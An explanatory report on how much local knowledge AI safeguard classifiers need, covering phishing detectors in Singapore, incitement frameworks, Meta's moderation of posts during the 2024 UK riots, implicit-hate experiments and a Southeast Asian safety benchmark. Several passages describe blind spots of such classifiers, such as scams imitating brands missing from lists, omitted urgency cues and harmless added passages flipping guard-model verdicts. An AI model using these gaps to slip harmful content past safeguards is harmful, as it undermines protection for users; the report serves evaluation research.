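Li and colleagues ran the detectors on 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 harmless ones from international sources, and on 10,000 unlabelled pages from web traffic in Singapore. DynaPhish, the alternative in two rows of the table, has no ready-made list, so when a page shows an unfamiliar logo, it searches Google for the brand's real website.

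| Detector | Source of brand knowledge | Recall, international test | Pages flagged in Singapore | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Original 277 brands | 40.2% | 54 | 17 |
| Phishpedia | DynaPhish (live search) | 37.2% | 583 | 481 |
| Phishpedia | KnowPhish | 72.8% | 353 | 333 |
| KPD | DynaPhish (live search) | 55.0% | 628 | 581 |
| KPD | KnowPhish | 86.9% | 699 | 681 |

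Replacing the hand-made list with KnowPhish raised Phishpedia's recall on the international test from 40% to 73%, less than double. In Singapore, the same change raised the number of phishing pages it caught from 17 to 333, almost twenty times as many. The old list seems to have been far less suited to Singapore than to the international pages. KnowPhish includes local targets such as DBS and SingPost, the national postal service. The comparison is limited because Li and colleagues checked only pages that a detector had flagged, so the number of phishing pages missed by all the detectors is unknown. A single campaign may also account for many of the 333.

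Phishpedia caught 148 more phishing pages in Singapore with live search than with KnowPhish's 20,000 brands. That is almost a third of the pages that live search caught, though Li and colleagues call the difference slight. They attribute it to little-known brands that have no Wikidata entry. Live search took about six seconds per page, compared with 0.16 for KnowPhish, and 102 of its flags were wrong.

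### What happens when a bank is missing from the list

Li and colleagues also examined the 655 phishing pages that KPD missed when using KnowPhish on the international test. In 54% of them, KPD could not identify any brand, for example because the logo differed from the stored versions or the language model extracted the wrong name. In another 30%, it wrongly decided that the page did not ask for login details. The remaining 16%, about 105 pages, imitated organisations that were not on the list, such as Bank Promerica and Minnesota's unemployment insurance scheme.

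KPD also raised 97 false alarms. In 45% of them it matched the page to the wrong brand, and in 43% the page was on a genuine domain missing from the brand's entry in the list. Li and colleagues found ownership records for at most 27% of the popular domains they checked, so the list was bound to have gaps.

A better language model did not make up for these gaps. GPT-4 identified brands slightly more accurately than GPT-3.5, which KPD normally uses (85.5% against 84.0%), but it did not improve KPD's recall. Some of the extra names it got right matched nothing in KnowPhish. Even a missing abbreviation can cause a miss. When KPD used live search, it stored "DBS Bank" but not "DBS", so it missed pages on which the language model had identified the brand as "DBS".

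If the token message impersonates a small regional bank that is not on the list, the detector finds no known brand on the linked page and labels it harmless, however crude the imitation. Recall for that bank's customers is close to zero even if overall recall stays at 87%. Looser logo matching might pair the page with another bank that has a similar logo, but then the detector would flag the small bank's genuine website too. Even if the bank is on the list, the detector treats its real login page as phishing when the bank moves that page to a domain missing from its entry.

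Small brands are therefore attractive to fraudsters, and some fraudsters already impersonate them. *Beware of phishing scams impersonating courier companies via Apple iMessage* (Quek, 2026) covers the wave of courier scams in November. The article's AI-generated summary lists TracX Logis, uParcel and Park N Parcel among the companies impersonated. These are much less prominent than SingPost, and a list based on Wikidata entries and website popularity could easily omit them.

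### An agent that investigates the site

ScamFerret (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) checks websites for scams without needing a list of brands. It is an agent, a language model that can choose and use tools. It receives a web address and a description of nine common signs of a scam. It then decides what to look up, reads the result and either continues or gives a verdict, within a limit of ten actions. Its nine tools can open pages, read their text and links, search the web and social media, and retrieve technical records such as a domain's registration date.

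Nakano and colleagues tested ScamFerret on 1,200 scam sites and 1,200 legitimate ones. The scams were fake online shops in English, German and Japanese, plus technical support, cryptocurrency and investment scams in English. With GPT-4, ScamFerret classified 97.2% of sites correctly across the four English scam types and 99.3% of shopping sites across the three languages. When GPT-4 instead received a single prompt with the text of the site's front page, its accuracy was 83.3% across the English scam types and 89.1% on shopping sites.

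Much of this gain may have come from a closer look at the site itself. On the English sites, GPT-3.5 mostly opened pages and read them, yet it improved from 80.3% to 93.8%, almost as much as GPT-4 did. Outside information may have helped more on shopping sites in three languages, where GPT-4 gained ten points and GPT-3.5 fewer than six. GPT-4 retrieved the domain registration record for almost every site and mentioned user reviews in 64% of its explanations, compared with 2% for GPT-3.5.

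A recent registration date is useful for the DBS message because it is suspicious whichever bank the page imitates. The model has to look up the date but needs no knowledge of Singapore, so an agent like this could help protect customers of a bank that no list includes. Nakano and colleagues did not test this, since their scam types did not include fake banks or couriers. Reviews are a weaker guide in small markets. Some of ScamFerret's 33 misses occurred because it found no complaints about a site and treated that as a sign of legitimacy. Few people are likely to have reviewed a fraudulent page aimed at one small bank's customers, especially on its first day.

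### Are universal warning signs enough?

Some signs of a scam are much the same in every country: urgency, threats to close an account, and requests for secrecy or a password. One could argue that a good model needs only these. A fraudster always has to get something from the victim, usually before the victim has time to check, so the pressure should show even if the model knows nothing about DBS.

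Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, provide some support for this view. They asked ChatGPT-4 to classify a mix of synthetic scam messages and legitimate ones. On its own, the model flagged 17.2% of the legitimate messages and missed 7.3% of the scams. When it had access to confirmed scam messages labelled with general signs such as "urgent language" and "account lock threat", those rates fell to 3.5% and 5.8%. The published examples contain no facts about any particular bank.

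However, many of those examples have the words "FAKE LINK" where the web address should be. Real messages don't have that label, and a detector has to work out whether the link is fake. If the test messages contained the same words, the task was much too easy. One example says that someone has requested a password reset and offers a link to cancel it. Genuine services send almost identical notices, which can sound urgent for good reason.

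The single-prompt test by Nakano and colleagues roughly measures how well general signs detect scams. GPT-4 received a list of such signs and the text of each site's front page. It caught 79% of the English scam sites but also flagged 12.5% of the legitimate ones. If one site in a hundred were a scam, only about one flag in 17 would be correct, compared with about one in three for the full ScamFerret system. General signs catch most scams but produce too many false alarms to justify blocking messages automatically.

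Cues such as urgency are also easier to remove than local evidence. A notice about incomplete delivery details can be worded calmly, and a fraudster who suspects detectors look for urgency can leave it out, but would find it much harder to put a fake page on DBS's own domain.

Another of Li and colleagues' tests in Singapore suggests that the two kinds of evidence work best together. When they removed the check for requests for login details, a general sign, and kept the brand and domain checks, KPD flagged 873 pages, of which 130 were false alarms. With the check restored, KPD raised 18 false alarms but missed 62 phishing pages it had caught without the check.

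## What must a classifier know to recognise incitement?

The same words can be harmless in one setting and help to start a riot in another, depending on who says them, to whom and when. Nobody can therefore draw up a list for detecting incitement like the list of a bank's domains that a detector can use to check a suspicious link. Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group that studies how speech leads to violence, explained this in an interview for The Markup's *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023).

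### The Rabat test and the dangerous speech framework

The UN's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013) concerns a treaty rule that obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The experts behind it were worried that states often left real incitement unpunished while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. They proposed a demanding test with six parts:

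1. **Context:** the social and political situation when the statement appeared and spread.
2. **Speaker:** the person's or organisation's standing with the audience.
3. **Intent:** the speaker must mean to incite. Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
4. **Content and form:** how provocative and direct the statement is, and how it argues.
5. **Extent:** how public the statement is, how many people it reaches and whether they have the means to act on it.
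6. **Likelihood, including imminence:** a reasonable probability that the statement would lead to action against the group. The action itself need not happen.

According to a one-page summary, *Threshold test* (2022), a statement must meet all six to count as a criminal offence.

Benesch's framework is meant to predict violence, not to punish speakers. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide* defines dangerous speech as any expression that can make its audience more likely to commit or condone violence against another group. An analyst considers the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium, and places the message on a scale from harmless to very dangerous. Only inflammatory content and an audience susceptible to it are always necessary. Benesch points out in *Dangerous speech* (2023) that the speaker's intent is not part of the definition.

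| Element | Rabat test | Dangerous speech framework | Can a classifier read it from the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Content and form | Message | Mostly, unless the message is in code |
| Intent | Intent | Not included | Sometimes, if the message openly calls for violence |
| Speaker | Speaker | Speaker | Rarely |
| Audience | Part of extent | Audience | Rarely |
| Reach and channel | Extent | Medium | No, but the platform has some of the data |
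| Situation | Context | Context | No |
| Risk of violence | Likelihood and imminence | The overall judgement | No, it depends on the other elements |

Both texts were written for human readers, so the last column is an inference. It suggests that a text-only classifier can assess one element fairly well but has to guess about most of the others. The Dangerous Speech Project advises analysts to have extensive knowledge of the language, culture and social conditions, or to get help from someone who does.

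Some of these facts are much easier to supply than others. A single sentence about the situation ("riots against Muslims began on Tuesday") applies to every post in the country that week, but facts about speakers must be supplied separately for each account. A platform has follower counts, but they don't show that an account with 300 followers belongs to a respected village elder. Reach is also hard to supply because a classifier that checks a post as it goes up has to predict how far the post will spread.

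Truth is not a separate element of either test. A true report of a murder can incite revenge, and the guide says that dangerous speech can be equally effective whether it is accurate, false or exaggerated. But falsehood matters in many cases. In 2017, people in India shared a clip that seemed to show a man kidnapping a child. The clip came from a Pakistani charity's film about child abduction, in which the child returns safely, but somebody had cut the ending and the charity's name. Mobs inflamed by this and similar rumours killed 33 people in India between January 2017 and July 2018. A classifier would have had good grounds to flag the clip if it could trace it to the charity, but not if it could detect only a worried parent's warning.

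The choice of test also affects what happens when a fact is missing. Under the Rabat test, a classifier that requires positive evidence for all six parts will label a message safe if it has no information about the speaker, so it will miss some incitement. On Benesch's scale, the same gap makes the rating less certain but doesn't determine it. The Rabat threshold makes sense for a court that can imprison people, but less so for a platform deciding whether to send a post to a human reviewer.

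According to the guide, dangerous speech is easiest to identify just before violence breaks out, when speakers openly call for it. Months or years earlier, it tends to be ambiguous or coded. Benesch adds that hateful speech works gradually and through repetition. A classifier that scores one message at a time cannot measure this cumulative effect.

### The riots after the Southport attack

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife killed three girls and injured ten other people at a dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. Police immediately arrested the attacker, Axel Rudakubana, who was British. Posts soon gave him a false name and claimed he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. People shared one such post more than six million times, according to *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual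 posts and can overrule them.

Police disputed the rumours at noon on 30 July, with little effect. That day a group threw bricks and petrol bombs at a mosque and set fire to a police car, injuring eight officers. Protests followed in 28 cities and towns, and many became riots. Rioters attacked refugee centres and hotels housing immigrants. A judge lifted the attacker's anonymity on 1 August to calm the situation, but the violence continued until 7 August.

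Three Facebook posts from those days later reached the Board:

- **The mosque post (31 July)** was text only. It called on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" were living.
- **The toddler post (31 July)** showed four bearded Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying blond toddler past the Houses of Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben. The caption included the words "Wake up".
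- **The giant post (4 August)** showed a huge, angry white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing several smaller Muslim men. It gave a time and place to gather in Newcastle on 10 August, with the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough" and the caption "Here we go again".

Both images were probably AI-generated. Users reported all three posts, but Meta's automated tools found no violation, left them up, and confirmed those decisions when the users appealed. No person at Meta reviewed any of the posts until the Oversight Board selected the cases. Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024) dates the selection to 3 December 2024, almost four months after the riots ended. Meta then removed the mosque post but defended keeping the other two. On 23 April 2025, the Board ruled that Meta should have removed all three.

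Meta has a Crisis Policy Protocol for tightening its moderation during emergencies. It told the Board that it had activated the protocol in August, but the ruling doesn't give the exact date. Meta designated the whole of the UK a "Temporary High-Risk Location" from 6 to 20 August, starting one day before the riots ended. During that period, it removed calls to bring weapons to any location in the country or to force entry to high-risk places. The Board found that Meta had acted too late, since all three posts were already up. Earlier activation might not have been enough, because none of the posts, as the Board describes them, openly asked people to bring weapons or force their way in. The Board's argument for acting sooner depends more on other steps Meta could have taken, such as searching for hashtags and briefing its reviewers.

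### Did the classifier lack a fact?

One way to find out what a classifier must know is to change the facts and see whether the correct label changes. The mosque post, which called for people to smash mosques and burn down buildings with migrants inside, would break Meta's rule against threats of serious violence even if nobody had attacked the dance workshop and the country had been calm. News of the riots makes removing the post more urgent, but the words alone are enough to label it, so the classifier's mistake was misapplying the rule.

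The best excuse for the error is that Meta's public rule only mentions threats against people. Internal guidance extends the rule to attacks on places when those attacks could kill or seriously injure someone. A safeguard model given only the public rule might have treated "smash mosques" as a threat to property. But the post also named buildings where people lived, so even the public rule should have been enough to identify the threat. Meta removed the post after a person reviewed it.

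The giant post is different because its label depends on events. If the earlier protests had been peaceful, "Here we go again" with a time and place could have announced another peaceful march, though the picture would still have been menacing. The Oversight Board accepted that "Enough Is Enough" could on its own be a non-violent statement about immigration. It ruled against the post because people had used the hashtag to organise the earlier riots and because those riots had targeted Muslims and immigrants. Both facts were less than a week old, so no model could have learned them from its training data.

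Supplying those facts might still not have produced the right label. Meta's staff had them when they reviewed the post and still found neither a threat nor a target, so missing facts could explain a failure by the classifier but not the staff's mistake. According to the Oversight Board's *New Cases Involve Posts Shared in Support of the UK Riots*, Meta said it favours maximum protection for speech about protests. The Board thought Meta's reading strained credulity. The Board's reading is more convincing, because the picture shows who is chasing whom, but the two disagreed about how to interpret an image and how much protection to give political speech.

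Knowing a local fact made Meta's judgement of the toddler post worse. Meta's rules at the time banned claims that Muslims in general were violent criminals, but allowed statements about what particular Muslims had done. Because Meta knew about the false rumour, it took the image to refer to the man or men "incorrectly accused" of the Southport stabbings, and concluded that the post was not about Muslims in general.

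The Board rejected Meta's reasoning. The picture shows four men instead of one, a boy instead of three girls, and London instead of Southport, and the plane recalls the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Board added that it would be strange to use disinformation driven by prejudice to excuse hate speech. A classifier with only the picture and no information about Southport would have had all the information it needed. A model that searched for recent news could have found the rumour and repeated Meta's mistake.

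So only one of the three posts clearly depended on a fact that a model might have lacked. Meta has not explained why its tools cleared the posts, and the tools may simply have misread the two images. Three posts are too few to estimate how common each kind of error is.

None of the three posts, as the Board describes them, repeated the false claim about the attacker's identity. For posts that did, the fact needed to judge them was available from 30 July, when police disputed the rumours. Fact-checkers working with Meta rated several posts containing the false name as false, and Meta reduced their visibility within hours of their being posted. The number of others they missed is unknown. The Board also cites a count of 1,060 posts on X from five accounts that had spread false information during the riots, of which only one had a Community Note, a correction written by volunteers.

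The Board also considered the Rabat factors. Two of the posts had little more than 1,000 views and the third had fewer, and the Board didn't claim that the users were influential. It reasoned that during severe disorder even an ordinary person's post could go viral and do great harm. None of the users answered its invitation to comment, and it gave no separate evidence about what each had intended. The Board therefore relied mostly on the riots in its argument on speaker, extent and likelihood. One sentence stating that anti-Muslim riots were under way across the UK would have given a model much of the Board's factual basis, just as one sentence about links is enough to judge many bank texts in Singapore.

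### When the message is in code

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (10 February 2026) deals with two posts from May 2025 in which local facts mattered less. In Ireland, an Instagram user posted a video condemning the racist abuse of a Black woman in the street. Another user commented that they wanted to have "glorious fun" with all the people out in the street, using monkey emojis to represent those people. In Brazil, a Facebook user shared a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey, captioned with a single monkey emoji. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football.

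Meta's classifier classified the Brazilian post as harmless. It took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify the language as English. Human reviewers rejected the appeals in both cases. Meta reversed its decisions only after the Board selected the cases.

Meta already had almost everything it needed to judge the Irish comment. Its public rules list the comparison of Black people with apes as an example of dehumanising speech, and its internal guidance lists the monkey emoji as a possible way to make that comparison. The insult is familiar in many countries, unlike the Kenyan political term "tugeges", which means little to most outsiders. The remaining clue was in the video above the comment. A classifier that received only the comment would lack that context, but the platform could supply the video without knowing anything about Ireland.

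The Brazilian post required somewhat more knowledge, because a reader has to know that the Brazilian players these clubs recruit are often Black. It also helps to know that rival fans have compared some of them to monkeys. These facts had been in the news for years, so a recent model would probably have learned them. A fault in Meta's routing system had also sent the post to a reviewer without Portuguese expertise.

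Flagging every monkey emoji would not work. The Board examined the 150 most popular public posts with the emoji on each of Facebook and Instagram over a year, and most were monkey videos, memes or pranks. Even in discussions about Black people, some users were condemning racism, and others seemed to be Black people joking about themselves. But a classifier that ignores emojis would miss a lot of abuse. A 2020 study of tweets to footballers, which the Board cites, found emojis in 29% of the racially abusive ones.

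Meta's settings may explain some of these misses better than any gap in knowledge. Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals, which means accepting more misses. It has also started using large language models for a second opinion, but mainly on content its systems have already flagged for removal, and none reviewed either of these two posts. Used this way, a better-informed model can prevent the removal of harmless posts, but it can't catch harmful ones that the first classifier missed.

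### Does it help to know who is named?

These rulings are individual cases. Researchers have measured the effect of background knowledge by adding it to large sets of labelled posts and checking whether classifiers improve. Lin (2022), in *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, used 12,143 tweets from American extremist groups. About half were hateful, and nine in ten of those were *implicit*, meaning they conveyed hatred without openly hateful words. One implicit tweet said that Charlottesville "was just the beginning", which a reader can understand only by knowing that white supremacists held a rally there in 2017.

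Lin's method had three steps:

1. A program called an entity linker found the names in each tweet and matched them to Wikipedia pages.
2. Lin added the first two sentences of each page to the tweet.
3. A language model turned the combined text into a list of 768 numbers, from which a small neural network predicted the label.

Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, repeated this on a larger version of the same collection, with 21,480 tweets. They also tried ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations between words, and background notes that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for each tweet. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The last column shows scores for sorting implicitly hateful tweets into types, such as irony, incitement and stereotyping.

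| Experiment | Added to the tweet | Hateful or not | Type of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Nothing | 65% | 52% |
| Lin | Wikipedia descriptions | 75% | 41% |
| Brook and Markov | Nothing | 72% | 51% |
| Brook and Markov | Wikipedia descriptions | 70% | 47% |
| Brook and Markov | ConceptNet | 74% | 50% |
| Brook and Markov | Notes by Gemini | 75% | 53% |

In Lin's results, the descriptions improved the detection of hate by ten points but lowered the score for identifying each of the six types. The score for irony, already the hardest type to identify, fell from 33% to 20%. This makes some sense, because a description of a basketball team or a politician doesn't show whether a writer is being sarcastic.

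The method that had raised the score by ten points lowered it by two in the second experiment. Brook and Markov blame the entity linker, which handles lower-case names poorly. It found a name in only 45% of the tweets. In a sample of 100 tweets, it missed 28 names and matched 18 to the wrong page. For a tweet about Donald Trump's applications for foreign workers' visas, it supplied a description of trump cards. Lin had noticed similar errors. For the Charlottesville tweet, the linker retrieved the city's population, and the classifier chose the wrong type of hate. When Lin replaced the population with a description of the rally, the classifier chose the right type.

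Linking errors don't explain why Lin got such a large gain with the same linker. Brook and Markov used a stronger model to represent the text, and their classifier scored seven points higher than Lin's without any added knowledge, so the descriptions may have had less to contribute. Their data also had a higher share of harmless tweets, so the scores are not directly comparable. Brook and Markov's estimate is probably safer because they averaged their results over ten runs.

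Gemini's notes worked best, but the gain was only three points, and not all of it came from facts. Brook and Markov's prompt asked for any "implicit meaning or sarcasm" as well as information about names and events, so Gemini was doing part of the interpretation. But when they asked Gemini to label the tweets directly, it scored only 70%. Newer models might do better at either task.

The notes also caused new errors. With the notes, the classifier missed 158 hateful tweets it had caught without them and flagged 187 harmless ones it had previously passed. One missed tweet called for the killing of all Christians. Gemini's note described such calls as hate speech under many definitions, but the classifier still labelled the tweet harmless, perhaps because the note made the whole text sound like a neutral description. One false alarm was a tweet warning against becoming a "groyper", a member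 of an American white nationalist movement. The note explained the movement's ideology, and the classifier seems to have treated this description of hateful people as evidence that the tweet was hateful.

That could also account for some of Lin's gain. The Wikipedia description of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, contains words such as "white supremacist". In a collection drawn from extremist accounts, a tweet that mentions Duke is likely to be hateful, so a classifier can score well by reacting to those words. On an ordinary platform, it would also flag journalists and anti-racism campaigners who mention Duke.

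In *Tox-BART*, Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) tested whether the relevance of the added knowledge matters. They had a language model write out the stereotype that each post implies, rather than classify the post. Along with each post, they gave the model 20 facts from a database, either the most relevant, the least relevant or a random selection. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a human-written one on a scale from 0 to 100.

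On the tweets from Lin's collection, the model scored 38.4 with no added facts, 47.2 with the most relevant facts from ConceptNet, 47.4 with the least relevant, and 48.3 with random ones. On a second collection, facts from ConceptNet lowered the score, and the most relevant ones lowered it most. The most relevant facts had a clear advantage over the least relevant and random ones in only one of the four combinations of database and collection, and there the model did even better with no facts.

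The "most relevant" facts were mostly irrelevant too. When two annotators checked 40 posts, they gave the facts from ConceptNet average scores below 1 on a five-point scale for how well they helped to explain the stereotype. Yadav and colleagues therefore compared three sets of mostly useless facts, so their result doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant. It does show that a model's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the content of the added text, which makes a gain like Lin's weak evidence that the facts helped. Neither Lin nor Brook and Markov ran a comparison with random descriptions. In Brook and Markov's experiment, however, the often mistaken Wikipedia text lowered the score, so extra text does not always help a classifier.

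All three experiments also used knowledge that changes slowly, such as who David Duke is or what happened in Charlottesville. Gemini could write about these because they were in its training data. It could not have written a useful note about the giant post on 4 August 2024, because the riots that gave "EnoughIsEnough" its meaning had begun only five days earlier.

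## How much of the error comes from missing facts?

Because even random facts can raise a model's score, as Yadav and colleagues found, a test for missing knowledge needs a control. It should run the same messages under three conditions:

- **No fact:** the model receives only the policy and the message.
- **Irrelevant fact:** it also receives a true sentence that has no bearing on the label. For the fictional DBS token message, this could be "DBS also owns the POSB brand."
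- **Deciding fact:** it receives the fact that settles the label, such as "Banks in Singapore do not send clickable links to retail customers."

If the model calls the DBS message safe under the first two conditions and harmful under the third, the missing fact explains the error.

The irrelevant fact matters because adding harmless text can change a safeguard model's verdict. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. When the models judged chatbot answers instead of requests, random passages usually changed fewer verdicts than passages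 on the same subject. The irrelevant fact should therefore be about the same subject as the message.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers run 200 messages through all three conditions and get these results (the numbers are invented):

| No fact | Irrelevant fact | Deciding fact | Messages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 120 | No error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 36 | The model lacked the fact |
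| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Any extra text changes the verdict |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 24 | Some other fault |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Extra text causes an error |

With no fact, the model makes 72 errors. The deciding fact corrects 48 of them, but the irrelevant fact also corrects 12 of those 48, so only the deciding fact corrects the other 36, or half the total. Without testing the irrelevant fact, researchers would attribute two-thirds of the errors to missing knowledge. A real test would probably produce a few messages in the other three possible patterns, and researchers should repeat each run because some models change their answers by chance.

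The remaining 24 errors could come from misread language, a local norm the model's judgments don't reflect, a misapplied rule or a wrong label in the test. Some may combine a missing fact with one of these faults. Researchers could translate the messages into English, or write the local norm into the policy, and run the classifier on them again.

A model may also fail to use the fact it is given. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) gave GPT-4o the relevant factual text for 1,000 questions it had got wrong, and found that the text did not always override the model's memory. Such errors would count among the 24, even though they began with a gap in the model's knowledge.

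The supplied fact must not reveal the label. A fact such as "Police have identified this message as a scam" would raise any model's score without testing whether it can use local knowledge. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) used a language model to remove from fact-checkers' articles every sentence that stated or strongly implied a verdict. Brook and Markov took the weaker precaution of asking Gemini for neutral background with a prompt that didn't mention hate speech, but its note on the tweet about killing Christians still mentioned hate speech.

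### The closest published tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run all three conditions on a safeguard model. The closest test on a moderation task is in *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which used Korean comments that Korean annotators had labelled as offensive or not. GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a note on the cultural background of each comment. Three GPT-4o moderators then judged 12 hand-picked comments with and without the notes. Their average accuracy rose from 67% to 92%, or nine more correct judgements out of 36. Three people from outside Korea improved from 22% to 61%.

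There was no irrelevant note for comparison, and a larger test was less encouraging. Among comments that Park and colleagues classed as requiring cultural knowledge, the three moderators agreed with one another on 54. With the notes, they were right on 76% of these, the same as GPT-4o alone without the notes. On comments about internet culture, accuracy rose from 65% to 81%. GPT-4o may already have known most of the facts in the first group, in which case the notes supplied facts that only the people lacked. For example, one comment mentioned the Northwest Youth League, which puzzled the participants from Indonesia and Germany but is part of recorded history.

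Fact-checking studies have given models larger amounts of correct evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims. Its accuracy was 81.0% with the claim alone and 87.3% with the correct evidence, a difference of four claims. On 55 claims about climate science, the correct evidence raised the number of correct judgments by only one. When a simple search method chose the evidence for AVeriTeC, accuracy fell to 38.1%, another sign that the wrong extra text can greatly reduce accuracy.

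The result was very different for biomedical claims. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) reports that giving a language model the correct evidence almost doubled its score, from 0.33 to 0.65 (F1 averaged over the labels), while evidence retrieved from a medical database raised it only to 0.34. Missing evidence therefore explained many of this model's errors but few of the other model's. The models, claims and scoring all differed, so it would be unwise to average the two results or apply either one to scams and incitement.

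Quizzing a model on the deciding facts would take less work than supplying them, but it would only show what the model knows, not whether that knowledge would have changed the verdict. A model can know a fact and still not use it. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) used 3,456 multiple-choice questions to check whether models knew that certain claims were false. It found that this knowledge was not enough to make them challenge the same claims when a user's question assumed they were true. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that models could also recognise some misinformation without knowing the relevant fact, by noticing inconsistencies and patterns in the text.

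### A benchmark for Southeast Asia

Without a direct test, one might look to benchmarks of local content. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, built one of the most ambitious, with 21,640 samples (13,830 prompts and 7,810 chatbot responses). It covers English and seven languages of Southeast Asia: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Fifty speakers of the regional languages worked on it, all of them students at a top university in the region. The benchmark has three subsets:

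| Subset | Source of the prompts | Prompts | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Three existing English safety tests, translated | 4,800 | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| In the wild | Native speakers writing about local topics | 6,020 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Content generation | Templates filled with local "things not to do" | 3,010 | 65.2 | 59.7 |

The scores are AUPRC on a scale from 0 to 100. Only the in-the-wild prompts are fully natively authored, although Tasawong and colleagues describe the benchmark that way. For these prompts, annotators chose 1,338 local topics and wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about each, in English and their own language. For the content-generation subset, Tasawong and colleagues collected 120 things that people should not do in each country. They used templates to turn these into English requests for articles, instructions or misleading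 posts, and translators put the requests into the regional languages. Four annotators labelled each request and GPT-4o's response to it.

Tasawong and colleagues say they tested 20 models, although their main results list 24. On average, the models scored 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English on general prompts, 6.1 lower on in-the-wild prompts and 5.4 lower on content-generation prompts. The subject and the deciding facts stay the same when the language changes, so this well-controlled comparison measures a language gap, not a gap in local knowledge. Newer models still have such language gaps. In *Harm or Humor* (2026), GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 90.2% on harmful humour in English and 83.1% in Arabic.

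The in-the-wild prompts mention local festivals, landmarks and public figures, yet GPT-4o scores almost perfectly on them. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar names do little to impair detection when the intent is clear. This also means that most of these prompts probably don't test local knowledge. One prompt that annotators labelled harmful for Thailand asks how to scold subordinates rudely, and judging it requires no knowledge of Thailand. Another asks for a post insisting that the sky lantern festival doesn't disturb flights, and judging that one does depend on a fact, though not one that only Thais would know.

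### Does the 30-point drop measure missing local knowledge?

GPT-4o scores 29.7 points lower on content-generation prompts than on general ones, even though both sets are in English. The two sets differ in ways that would lower the score of even a model with perfect local knowledge, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of missing facts. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the models' average drop of 36.4 points to a limited understanding of regional taboos, which is close to saying that missing facts explain it.

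One difference is the share of harmful prompts, which the appendix gives as 58% in the general subset and 22% in the content-generation subset. A random guesser's AUPRC would therefore fall from 58 to 22, which is almost exactly the average drop. This doesn't mean the lower share explains the whole drop, because a perfect classifier would score 100 on both sets. For a classifier between those extremes, the effect on precision follows from Bayes' rule:

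P / (1 − P) = s / (1 − s) × r / a

where P is precision, s is the share of harmful items, r is recall and a is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. If its skill is the same on both sets, r and a don't change. The factor s/(1 − s) falls from about 1.39 to 0.29, so the odds that a flagged prompt is harmful fall by about four-fifths. A precision of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes 80%, or about 4 to 1.

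AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so this formula gives a limit on the effect of the lower harmful share. The harmful share ranges from 4% for Myanmar to 40% for the Philippines, and the benchmark averages the countries' scores. With the same skill it showed on general prompts, GPT-4o should score at least 74 on the content-generation set. This is a minimum because it assumes the same precision at every level of recall, and any variation would raise the average. The lower harmful share can therefore explain at most 21 of the 30 points. The result for Myanmar is also uncertain, since it depends on only eight harmful prompts in English but counts for a seventh of the average.

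### Prompts that annotators called sensitive

Much of the remaining error comes from the labels. Annotators could label a prompt "sensitive" if it might upset some people without being harmful, and prompts without a clear majority received the same label. Of the 3,010 content-generation prompts, 1,576 (52%) were labeled sensitive. Because most safeguard models output only "safe" or "harmful", Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Flagging a sensitive prompt therefore counted as a false alarm, and passing a sensitive response counted as a miss.

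The appendix also gives results without the sensitive items. It leaves out GPT-4o, but these are the English scores for some of the other models:

| Model | General | Content generation | Content generation without sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0 | 67.9 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B | 90.9 | 65.4 | 90.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 56.7 | 89.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 45.5 | 76.5 |
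| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 46.0 | 75.5 |
| Average of 22 models | 87.3 | 50.9 | 80.3 |

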